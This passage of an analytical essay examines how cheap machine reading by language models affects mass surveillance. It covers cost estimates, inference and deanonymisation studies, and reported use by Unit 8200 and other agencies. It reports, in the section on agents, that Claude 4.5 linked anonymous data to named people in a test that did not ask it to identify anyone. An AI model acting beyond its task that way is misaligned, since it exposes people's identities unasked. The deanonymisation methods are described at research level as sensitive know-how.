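4. So people have lost a protection that no law gave them and no legislature voted to remove.

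In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, while one hired to spy on you bugs your home and reports what you said. Phones, payment cards and cheap storage turned surveillance into mass surveillance years ago. Spying remained small-scale because a person had to listen to the conversations and interpret them. Schneier expects AI to remove that limit.

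The distinction roughly matches the one between metadata and content, but it depends more on the work involved than on the type of data. For example, a recording that nobody has played is content, but by Schneier's account the spying has hardly begun.

By 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had made the same point. The Argument, an American magazine, quotes him as writing that the volume of information would once have been hard to sort through, but that AI could have it all "transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". He also concluded that broader collection would become more attractive. That seems likely, because MI5 planned to double its collection even when it could not keep up with what it had, and an agency that can keep up has even less reason to limit what it collects.

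Kevin Bankston, a lawyer, and Ashkan Soltani, a technologist, tried to turn the loss of such protections into a legal test. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took a large team, so police rarely did it. (The "tiny constable" of the title is Alito's joke about the only eighteenth-century equivalent, an officer small and patient enough to hide in the suspect's coach.)

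Alito gave no figures, and Bankston and Soltani supplied them:

| Method | Cost of 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. The rule fits the court's decisions. The justices allowed beepers on public roads in the 1980s, when a beeper cut the cost by only a little more than half, but objected to GPS, which cut it several hundredfold. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Critics could object that the rule punishes police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that ordinary efficiency is welcome, and that the rule is for sudden jumps in police power that come with no new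 safeguards.

Their sums cover only the cost of acquiring the location data and explicitly exclude the cost of reviewing it. That omission hardly matters for locations. For intercepted conversations, though, reviewing was the expensive part, and language models have made it cheaper. If the tenfold rule applied to reading, even the strong model's saving would be 26 times the rule's threshold.

### Testing the premises

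The first premise, that agencies collected more than they could read, is well supported, but the shortage of analysts did not protect everyone equally. MI5's paper makes an exception for its highest-priority investigations, where staff did go through the data. The shortage never gave much protection to people the state had singled out. It mostly protected the millions in bulk collection who interested nobody, along with minor suspects in low-priority cases and people like a suspect's cousin. East Germany also shows that a government could overcome the shortage if it was willing to put as much of its population to work on surveillance as East Germany did.

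The second premise is the weakest. Surveillance has harmed people without anybody reading what they wrote. The GPS tracker in *Jones* collected no content. Contact chaining could place a stranger's number in the NSA's corporate store because of who had called whom. A tax investigator can do a fair amount of harm with a list of websites and visit times, and The Intercept reported that a GCHQ programme called MILKWHITE made some of the agency's stores of internet metadata available to the tax authority, MI5 and several police bodies.

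Unread records can also be searched later. American banks send the Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, about four million reports of suspicious activity a year. According to McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, FinCEN reads almost none of them, but immigration agents run about a million queries a year against the database. A report that nobody has read will still come up when an agent searches for the customer's name. The customer's privacy therefore depends on nobody having a reason to look, which is a different and weaker protection than a shortage of readers.

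People also censor themselves when they believe they are being watched. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney (2026) warn that AI will make this chilling effect severe enough to threaten democratic societies. A shortage of analysts reassures only people who know about it and expect it to last. Someone who wrongly thinks a machine reads everything will keep as quiet as someone who is right. Language models make it more reasonable to fear being watched, whatever a particular agency does with them.

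The shortage of analysts' time sometimes hurt innocent people too. Suppose metadata links a man to a suspect, and 400 unread messages about a wedding would explain why. If nobody has time to open them, he stays on the list. A model that reads them might clear him, or it might mistake the wedding talk for code. More reading can therefore help someone who is already on the list.

Being read was one of several harms of surveillance, and the one that the shortage of analysts kept rare. Metadata could show that two people were in touch, but somebody generally had to read or listen to learn that one of them despised the governor, was having an affair or had lost her faith. A machine can now note all three without human involvement. Some would say that nothing has happened until an official sees the note. That position was easier to defend when machines screened messages with keyword filters, which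 could not have written such a note.

The third premise holds on cost. It holds less well for languages with little recorded speech, where transcripts and translations are still poor, and it applies only if the agency has the messages in readable form.

### What limits an agency now

Many messages never reach an agency in readable form because apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that carries a message from reading it. The estimate for the city holds only if the agency has everyone's messages as plain text. In London, getting them would mean breaking into millions of phones or forcing companies to weaken their products. In China, where most people use a domestic app without end-to-end encryption, the government can ask the company for them. The fall in the price of reading therefore matters most where the state already had access to messages.

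Agencies worried about access long before anyone could automate reading. In 2012 the Home Office estimated that British police and intelligence agencies could get only 75% of the communications metadata they wanted, and expected the share to drop. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that its impact was "only partially dependent on the number of analysts", since it also needed new accesses, techniques and tools. MI5 wrote in a March 2010 paper that it could not meet all the requests for new collection even at full capacity. An agency that cannot collect everything it wants gains less from machine reading than the PRESTON figures suggest.

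Computing power becomes an obstacle at the scale of the whole internet, though it isn't one for PRESTON or a city. The committee's figure of 204 million emails a minute comes to about 294 billion a day. At 125 tokens each, reading them would cost $2.1 billion a year with the cheap model and $172 billion with the strong one. The three British agencies had £1.9 billion between them in 2011–12. These sums also assume that suppliers could find enough chips to fill such a large order at the list price, which is doubtful. Agencies will therefore still use filters, if only to discard spam before it reaches a model.

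A supplier may refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance. Anthropic would not drop its ban on this use, and the US Department of War responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Dwarkesh admires the refusal but does not expect it to prevent such surveillance for long, because by 2028 a government could run an open model that is good enough. Open models may be good enough to sort ordinary messages sooner, since a cheap model can do that work.

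Legislatures could also restore some of the limits that scarce analyst attention once placed on surveillance. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a cap on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. The effect of such a budget would depend partly on whether using a model to read a million messages counted as one search, a million or none.

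The hardest limit to remove is probably the shortage of people to follow up what the machine finds, which also held back the invented listening station. Suppose that one in a thousand of PRESTON's five million items deserved a follow-up, and that each follow-up took 20 hours. The 5,000 follow-ups would take 100,000 hours and cost $5 million in staff time, compared with $800 for the machine reading. Using five cars to follow each of the 5,000 people for four weeks would cost $924 million.

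For the 2012 Olympics, MI5 planned for double its normal number of leads, with peaks of perhaps four times. To cope, it moved staff out of personnel and IT, suspended some investment programmes and cut lower-priority work. MI5 also told the committee that better intelligence was uncovering some plots earlier, when there can be less evidence to prosecute, and that disrupting them took more effort as a result. A model that reads everything would find more plots at the stage Naseer's had reached when British prosecutors let him go.

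Barak's post suggests why this limit may not last. Authoritarian governments have always needed a large, obedient bureaucracy, and AI could supply one that does not leak, refuse orders or go home and read the news. In Barak's example, the leaders of a tax agency staffed by AI could open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. Each AI auditor might behave properly without any information about why it was given a particular name. Barak thinks current models can do much of the work, or nearly so.

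The example works because a tax investigation is mostly paperwork, as is refusing a visa, freezing a bank account or turning someone down for a government job. An arrest still takes police officers, and a fair trial takes evidence, lawyers and months of work. A security service hunting bombers mostly needs arrests and trials, so it will soon run short of people again, but a government that wants to make life difficult for everyone who complained about the well could do much of that through paperwork.

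## What a language model does that a filter could not

Having a language model read text at low cost is useful to an agency only if it produces something that older software did not. A good analyst with enough time could do nearly everything described below, so the comparison here is with the keyword filters, classifiers and databases of earlier decades. The difference is one of degree if the older software could do a job slowly or badly, and one of kind if it could not do the job however much computing the agency bought.

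### Selecting by a description

A language model can search messages using only a description, such as "people who blame the governor for hardship, leaving out anyone who is just passing on the news", whereas a keyword filter needs words and a classifier needs examples. The model checks each message against the description and returns yes or no, with a reason if the analyst wants one. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of an analyst who asks who is organising a protest and finds someone whose messages never use the word "protest".

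A language model can find messages like the complaint about the well, which contains no telltale word, threatens nobody and breaks no law. It can also distinguish the governor's critics from admirers, which a classifier could not, and it needs no examples. An official could have a list of discontented people within hours of deciding to look for them, provided the messages are in a language the model handles well.

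Software has searched by meaning, in a sense, since the late 1980s. *Computer information retrieval using latent semantic structure*, a patent from that time, describes how to compress a table of which words occur in which documents into a kind of map. Words that appear alongside similar words end up close together on the map, so a search for "doctor" can return a document that mentions only a "physician". Modern systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Searching this way takes little computation because the network processes each text once, and after that the software only compares numbers.

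However, a text can be close to a query without meeting its conditions. "The mayor paid the contractor to keep quiet" and "The contractor paid the mayor to keep quiet" would sit very near each other on such a map. A search for complaints "but not about taxes" may well return complaints about taxes. A language model sorts texts by subject better than older software, and it can also check conditions that the older software could not, such as who did what to whom or what the writer thinks of it.

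Descriptions are also vaguer than keywords. Any two people can agree on whether a message contains the word "bomb", but if an analyst asks for "extremists", the result depends on how the model interprets the word. A small change in the wording of the request may select different people.

### Using context and summarising

Keyword filters and classifiers mostly judge each message alone. They can do nothing with "What we talked about at your uncle's", but a model that also has the previous month's messages may find one that mentions a loan and the uncle's kitchen, which suggests what the conversation was about. Just Security notes that models can interpret allusive language and use general knowledge, while earlier tools handled each communication in isolation. Until now, the context needed to understand such a message came from a linguist or analyst who had followed the same target for months.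 No earlier software supplied it for ordinary conversation, so this is also a difference in kind, not just degree.

The surrounding messages offer the best chance of telling a real wedding invitation from a plot disguised as one. A real wedding usually produces weeks of messages about details such as the hall deposit and the seating plan, followed by photographs. If the plotter's messages contain none of this, and the plotter asks where to buy a large amount of fertiliser, a model could flag the mismatch.

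But a careful plotter can supply false context. Naseer's earlier emails had named several women, so a model given the whole series might have classed his search for a wife as genuine. Missing context is also weak evidence unless the agency sees most of what a person writes, because the two families may have planned everything in person or on an encrypted app.

Summarising a long exchange also used to be a linguist's job. Software could at best produce a topic label or a list of characteristic words, and an analyst can't tell from "hall, Friday, deposit, cousin" whether the couple can afford the hall. A language model can turn an hour-long meeting into a page, as Schneier points out. But a summary leaves things out before anyone knows what will matter, and one of 400 messages about a wedding could easily omit the message in which a cousin asks to borrow a van. In *Large language models and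 intelligence analysis*, Adam C and Carter (2024) compared a model that drafts intelligence reports to "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and substantial revision. Adam C was GCHQ's chief data scientist. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a reader still can't tell from a summary what it omits.

### Answering questions across many documents

In the early 2000s, long before today's chatbots, American intelligence agencies funded a research programme called AQUAINT. It aimed to let analysts ask a series of connected, complex questions about huge collections in many languages, according to NIST's *Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence*. LDC's *AQUAINT-2 Information-Retrieval Text Research Collection* notes that most retrieval systems of the time returned only links to documents. Researchers built much of the technology as separate components. One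 related project, TimeML, worked on expressions of time and planned software that would put events in order and compare them across documents.

About twenty years later, analysts still often had to comb through large amounts of uncertain and conflicting material, according to *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*, a DefenseScoop article about a newer research programme.

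A language model can do the work of many of those separate parts. Typically, a search brings up documents that look relevant, then the model reads them and writes an answer that cites them. Schneier's examples include identifying people's confidants by whom they tell secrets to, and uncovering an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, who then pass them on. Wartime traffic analysts also drew organisation charts, but they worked from who transmitted to whom. No database has a column for "secret" or "instruction", so software has to identify these from the text.

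A governor's office could ask a language model what the province is angriest about and whose complaints other people repeat. A complaint about a well would be one piece of evidence among thousands, and the answer might name its sender or only count them in a percentage.

AQUAINT had the same goal, so this is a difference of degree, though a very large one. The main weakness is the search step. If the search misses a document, the model never reads it, and the answer looks just as complete. Adam C and Carter thought that extracting facts from a massive collection and tracking how they changed would be "game-changing", but that the models of 2024 were not ready. They wanted analysts to be able to check a model's sources and see the evidence for and against its conclusions. Models can now cite the documents they retrieve, but according to Just Security, this is unproven in intelligence work.

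### Agents that choose the next search

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and decide what to do next based on the results. Contact chaining also based new searches on earlier results, but it followed a fixed rule and fetched every contact of every number. An agent could read what the 75 contacts at the first hop have written and follow up only the four that look odd. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) quotes a researcher, Li, who says that an agent can make plans and is therefore "not like a static search query".

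Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this on search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006 with users' names removed. They chose 40 long histories with recurring places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. The agent started with a rough profile, perhaps a profession and a town, then searched professional directories, institutions' websites and archived pages until one person fitted. It named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had picked promising histories and had no list of correct answers, so ten out of 40 can't be treated as a success rate. But each of the ten names linked a known person to a search history that might include searches about illness, debt or family trouble.

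In a separate test, Ko and colleagues gave agents two sources of invented data, one anonymous and one named. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous data to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though the task did not ask it to identify anyone. Telling agents to protect privacy reduced these links, but the agents also did worse at the task. An AI agent used by an intelligence agency might therefore identify people nobody had asked about, which matters for the rules on masking names.

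A language model agent can choose the next search, which used to be the analyst's job, so it differs in kind from earlier software. This is also the operation closest to what settled Naseer's case, because when "wedding" might be code, an agent can search for a hall booking or a purchase of chemicals. It can't find what no database holds, such as a former girlfriend's testimony that the wedding was off. An early mistake may also shape everything that follows, since an agent that wrongly treats "wedding" as code will search for more code.

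### Learning what no message states

A language model can infer facts that the writer never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) quotes a comment about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 worked out that the writer lived in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example with more clues, in which the writer mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the sunset prayer), the price of karak (a spiced tea), and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The writer probably lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33.

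Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking them to guess eight traits, including age, sex, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

The test was easier than an agency's task in some ways. The researchers took comments from forums that were likely to contain personal details. They graded the difficulty of each label on a five-point scale, and 74% fell in the two easiest grades. They had no independent record of who the users were, so they read the profiles and labelled the traits themselves, and a "correct" answer was one that agreed with a careful human reader. The experiment is good evidence that a model can replace a human profiler, but weaker evidence that the resulting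 profiles are accurate.

Other tests did have independent answers. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) reports that GPT-4 identified the first language of non-native speakers from their English texts 91.7% of the time, a record for that test. It had no special training for the task, and it explained its answers by pointing to clues such as spelling mistakes and phrases translated word for word. The old NSA advice to look for people writing in a language unusual for their location becomes more useful if software can also identify their first language.

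Political loyalty is harder to infer from a single text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models classify Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and would be about 0.5 for random guessing. On non-political posts, GPT-4o scored 0.61 when it judged each user's comments from one forum alone, and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgements about each user. Posts about religion or economics revealed more than posts about sport or music. But all the users were active, popular members of partisan forums, and the model had only two options. Most people are less committed, and many support neither side.

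Some results are much weaker. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested models' personality estimates from 555 interviews against the speakers' own answers to a questionnaire. The best correlation was 0.27, so those estimates accounted for about 7% of the variation between people. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) found little evidence that models could infer demographic traits from individual posts any better than by guessing the most common category.

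These results are fairly consistent. Models are good at inferring traits that leave factual clues, such as where someone lives or what language they grew up with, and poor at inferring character. They also do much better with a long history than with a single message, and an agency with a bulk store has long histories. A model given only the complaint about the well could infer little more than where its sender lives. With a year of the sender's messages, it might also infer the sender's trade, religion and likely vote, though some of those inferences would be wrong.

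### Identifying an author

An agency usually knows which account or phone sent a message, but not always who was using it. Stylometry tries to identify a writer from habits of style, such as how often the person writes "since" instead of "because". Each habit reveals very little, but hundreds together can distinguish one writer from another. *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) tested stylometry on 100,000 blogs, using about 1,200 features of each post that were chosen to exclude its topic.

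*Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), a blog post about the study, reports that when the researchers removed three posts from a blog and treated them as anonymous, the software's first guess was the right blog 20% of the time. If it answered only when it was confident, it found half as many authors, but 80% of its answers were right. When the anonymous text came from a different blog by the same person, its first guess was right only about 12% of the time. Writers could defeat the method by deliberately changing their style.

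*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used what people write about, which stylometry had ignored. A model turns each person's posts into a short profile, and an embedding search finds the most similar profiles in another collection. A model then compares the most likely candidates and picks one or none. A final step scores confidence in each match so that the researchers can discard doubtful ones.

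The researchers tested the method in three ways. The table gives the share of people it matched correctly when they set the threshold so that 99% of its proposed matches were right. The older method is adapted from one that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers in 2008.

| Task | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
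| Match a Reddit user's posts in one film forum to the same user's posts in others | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier comments to later ones, after a gap of a year | 10,000 | about 0% | about a third |

The film test was the hardest because the profiles contained only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had just one film in common between their two profiles. People who write more are easier to find. At 90% precision, the method found 3% of the users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

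Lermen and colleagues also gave an agent web access and asked it to identify 338 Hacker News users from descriptions without names. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. The cost was $1 to $4 per user.

None of the people in these tests was really hiding. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links and names. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such people are probably easier to identify than most. For the Reddit tests, they split each account in two, but someone with a secret account may write quite differently on it than on their main one.

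One of their results looks stronger than the data can support. They report that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the method would find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That requires fewer than about one wrong match per million profiles that have no true match, but the test had only 5,000 such profiles. Even if the method made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could be one in 1,700. At that rate, only one or two of every hundred people it named would be the right person.

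The latest models can sometimes name the author of a text without being given a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access, yet it named the right reviewer 55% of the time. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, nearly twice the share named by Claude Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier.

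Fable can do this only for people whose writing was probably in its training data. It correctly attributed 69% of comments by the most active Reddit users but 2% of those by users with no recent activity in the forum. It also did worse on short texts. Disguising one's style helps less than it did in 2012, because the content still gives clues. After another model paraphrased the Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%.

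An agency's data is harder to work with than the data in these tests in some ways and easier in others. Private messages are shorter than forum posts, are often in a dialect, and often refer to things both people already know. Most people have published too little for a model to recognise them, and some targets disguise their writing. But the agency may hold years of a person's messages along with their contacts and locations, and it can often shorten the list of candidates. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the conference's list of reviewers, its success rate rose from 55% to 76%. For an agency, the most realistic use is probably to match a new, unregistered phone to an old phone whose owner it knows. Nobody has published a test on data like that.

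### How much agencies already had

Sceptics can reasonably object that agencies had much of this before language models. Programs that pick the names of people and places out of text date from the 1990s, as do programs that chart the links between them. According to NIST, the NSA's entry in the 1997 retrieval tests ranked documents by "semantic closeness". Just Security, which is critical of surveillance with language models, accepts that by 2013 the NSA had sophisticated tools for searching and analysing intercepts.

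Some test results also support the sceptics. In Lee and colleagues' Reddit test, the best conventional classifier scored 0.58 on single texts and GPT-4o scored 0.62. Older software was also already good when it had plenty of structured data. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix experiment with a pool of 1,000 users. Given eight of a person's film ratings, the 2008 method found the right user at least 98% of the time and GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5.

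Earlier methods did much worse with ordinary writing. In the LinkedIn test, embedding search alone, the modern form of semantic search, found 4.4% of the people at 99% precision. Adding a language model that read and compared the top 100 candidates raised this to 45.1%. That is a large gain over the best earlier method, even though the embedding search already had the advantage of profiles written by a language model.

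Language models mostly do what people could already do. Nico Dekens, an executive at the intelligence software company ShadowDragon, told MIT Technology Review that in practice "they're doing what a competent investigator would do". But competent investigators were scarce, and their managers kept them for cases that seemed to matter. Building a classifier took engineers and labelled examples, and writing a good database query took training. A provincial police office can now type its question in a sentence, and can ask about matters that no agency would have had an analyst investigate for a week, such as who is complaining about a well.

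## Known uses by intelligence and security agencies

Several intelligence agencies now use language models or are building their own, but the public evidence is uneven. Official statements are usually reliable about whether an agency uses a tool and vague about everything else. Leaked documents give more detail, though they may describe plans that were never carried out. Unnamed sources can describe daily practice, but outsiders can't question them and don't know their motives. The weakest evidence is the inference that an agency probably does something because the technology allows it.

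News stories also tend not to distinguish clearly between tools in development, tools an agency is testing and tools analysts use every day. The table gives the furthest stage that the evidence supports.

| Agency | Tool | Stage | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 (Israel) | Cloud archive of Palestinian phone calls | Routine use from 2022 | Leaked documents and unnamed sources, with partial confirmation from Microsoft |
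| Unit 8200 | Smaller language models for transcription, translation and classification | Routine use by early 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Unit 8200 | Large language model for spoken Arabic | In training in late 2024 | A public talk and unnamed sources |
| CIA | Chatbot for openly available material | Routine use by 2024 | Official statement |
| NSA | AI for triage | Under study in September 2026 | Official statement |
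| Chinese state bodies | Opinion monitoring in minority languages | Some testing by 2025 | Procurement documents and similar records |

### Unit 8200's large model

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's rough equivalent of the NSA. In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that the unit was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* cites three Israeli security sources who confirmed that the model existed.

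Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who claimed to have led the project, had already described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. +972 Magazine calls Sayedoff an intelligence officer, while the Irish Examiner's reprint of the Guardian's story, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, refers to a former military intelligence technologist. The talk is the best evidence for the project because Sayedoff gave it openly and was proud of the work.

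According to Sayedoff, the army set up a team after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The early hope was that AI agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. The team made little progress at first because OpenAI refused to let the unit run its model on the army's closed network, and the models of the time could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. The team then had to build its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model. The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025) quotes Sayedoff as saying, "We had no clue how to train a foundation model." The army gained that expertise after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when it called up reservists who had built language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

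Sayedoff said the team had tried to gather "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". One source put the training data at 100 billion words, only part of which came from surveillance. The reports also mention millions of intercepted conversations. Ten million conversations of 1,000 words each would supply a tenth of the total, so either most of the words came from elsewhere or the unit used far more than ten million conversations.

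Calls with no intelligence value were still useful for training. One source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say that they are waiting outside the school, and said such a call is "gold" for the model because transcripts of spoken Arabic hardly exist online. An agency normally has good reason to discard such calls, which take up storage and waste analysts' time. Training a model gives it a reason to keep them, especially calls in dialects that people seldom write down.

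The sources expected the finished model to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, suggested that such a model could be used to find out whether two people had ever met. Some of the company's employees worked on the project as reservists. Another source, who had followed the army's work on language models, said that AI helped prevent shootings and also made it easier to track human rights activists and monitor Palestinian building in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control.

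The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. The main disclosures since then concern where the unit kept its recordings and have not resolved this question.

Goshen warned that models sometimes give answers that make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called them "guessing machines" and said that the people who use these tools often did not build them and tend to trust them more. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thought a model might detect threats humans would miss but might also draw false connections.

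The army would not discuss the model. It told +972 Magazine that professionals oversee its use of technology in a rigorous process designed to ensure accuracy. It did not answer The Guardian's questions about how it prevents its models from adding to errors and bias, or how it protects the privacy of Palestinians whose data it uses for training.

### The smaller models

Unit 8200's smaller language models are better evidence of what has changed, because officers were already using them by early 2025. According to +972 Magazine's sources, these models classify material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and make keyword searches more efficient. One is used to find words that suggest "troublemaking". Two sources said the models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another said the army had used language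 models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid.

A system that looks for anger would correctly flag the complaint about the well if the town were in the West Bank and the governor were an Israeli officer.

Translation also changed who could use the intercepts. Commanders in the West Bank once had to wait for Unit 8200's language centres to supply material, but they can now read raw intelligence in Hebrew and choose people to arrest from growing lists. One source said the reason for the arrests is sometimes just "a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month".

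A shortage of people to follow up leads hinders the Israeli army less than it would a security service that has to bring suspects to trial. The army can hold a Palestinian in administrative detention for six months, and then extend the detention, without charge and on secret evidence. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough. A longer list of suspects can therefore lead to more arrests without much more investigation. The sources considered the scale of the arrests a more pressing problem than the accuracy of the models.

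They also said that the models, combined with large-scale surveillance, had significantly increased arrests. But they gave no figures, and the army was making far more arrests after October 2023 anyway because of the war. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the extra arrests resulted from the software.

### The archive of phone calls

In August 2025 the same three news organisations reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. The evidence for this storage is stronger than the evidence for either set of language models.

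+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the idea to 2015, when Palestinians carried out a wave of stabbings. Many attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, and some had not planned anything a day earlier. Contact chaining is little use against someone with no contact with a suspect. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, responded by "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer who served under him.

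One result was a system called "noisy message", which gives each text message between Palestinians in the West Bank a risk rating. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, it looks for suspicious words and can pick out messages about weapons or wanting to die. The unit was still using it in 2025. From that description, it is closer to the keyword alarms of the 1960s than to a language model, and it would probably rate the complaint as riskier than anything in the plot because the complaint contains the word "killing".

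Sariel took command of Unit 8200 in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later that year. The unit's own servers could then hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, whom it had to choose in advance. With Microsoft's Azure cloud, it could store the calls of millions of people, usually for about a month. If someone later came under suspicion, officers could listen to that person's earlier calls. The unit had moved from targeted to bulk collection. It had access to the calls because Israel controls the Palestinian telephone infrastructure.

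The project's slogan inside the unit was "a million calls an hour". That would be 24 million calls a day among roughly five million people, or about five each, so the goal is at least plausible.

According to the leaked files, Azure's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, the equivalent of about 200 million hours of audio. Some of it may have belonged to other military units. If a quarter of it was phone calls, that would be 50 million hours. At the FBI's planning rate of 1,000 hours a year per linguist, 50,000 linguists would need a year to listen to those calls. Software could transcribe them for $5 million, at ten cents per hour of audio.

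Intelligence sources said that officers used the archive to prepare airstrikes in Gaza, and that before a strike in a crowded area they examined calls made by people nearby. In the West Bank, one source said, officers used the archive to find "the excuse" when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Others insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. It did not prevent the attack of 7 October. That failure doesn't prove that the archive is useless, but no outside body has published a review of the claimed successes comparable to the American review of the Section 215 cases.

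### Microsoft's response

In May 2025, before the archive became public, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence to date that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft then disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

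In August the Israeli army had told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found.

But Microsoft confirmed only part of the story. Its privacy rules kept investigators from opening the customer's files, so they looked only at the company's own business records, such as accounts and emails. These showed that the ministry was storing data and using AI, but not that the data consisted of phone calls. Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms of service by storing surveillance data on Azure, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

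Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in mid-2026, left the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The company still sells the ministry AI services, including translation. In a joint letter with other rights groups, Access Now complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active.

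The archive probably still exists. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), sources told the Guardian that the unit had planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the story came out. Like Anthropic's refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon, Microsoft's decision denied a government one supplier, but other suppliers were available.

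### American and British statements

American officials have described their use of AI only in general terms. In September 2026 David Imbordino told a conference in Washington that the NSA was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more", and that volume "has always been a problem". According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), he expected AI to soon help analysts evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than current methods, which can take days or weeks.

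Imbordino is the NSA's cybersecurity chief, so the remarks may have been more about computer intrusions than people's conversations. They were also mostly about the future. They show that a senior official still considers triage a bottleneck and expects AI to relieve it, but they don't show that the NSA has started using language models to read intercepted messages.

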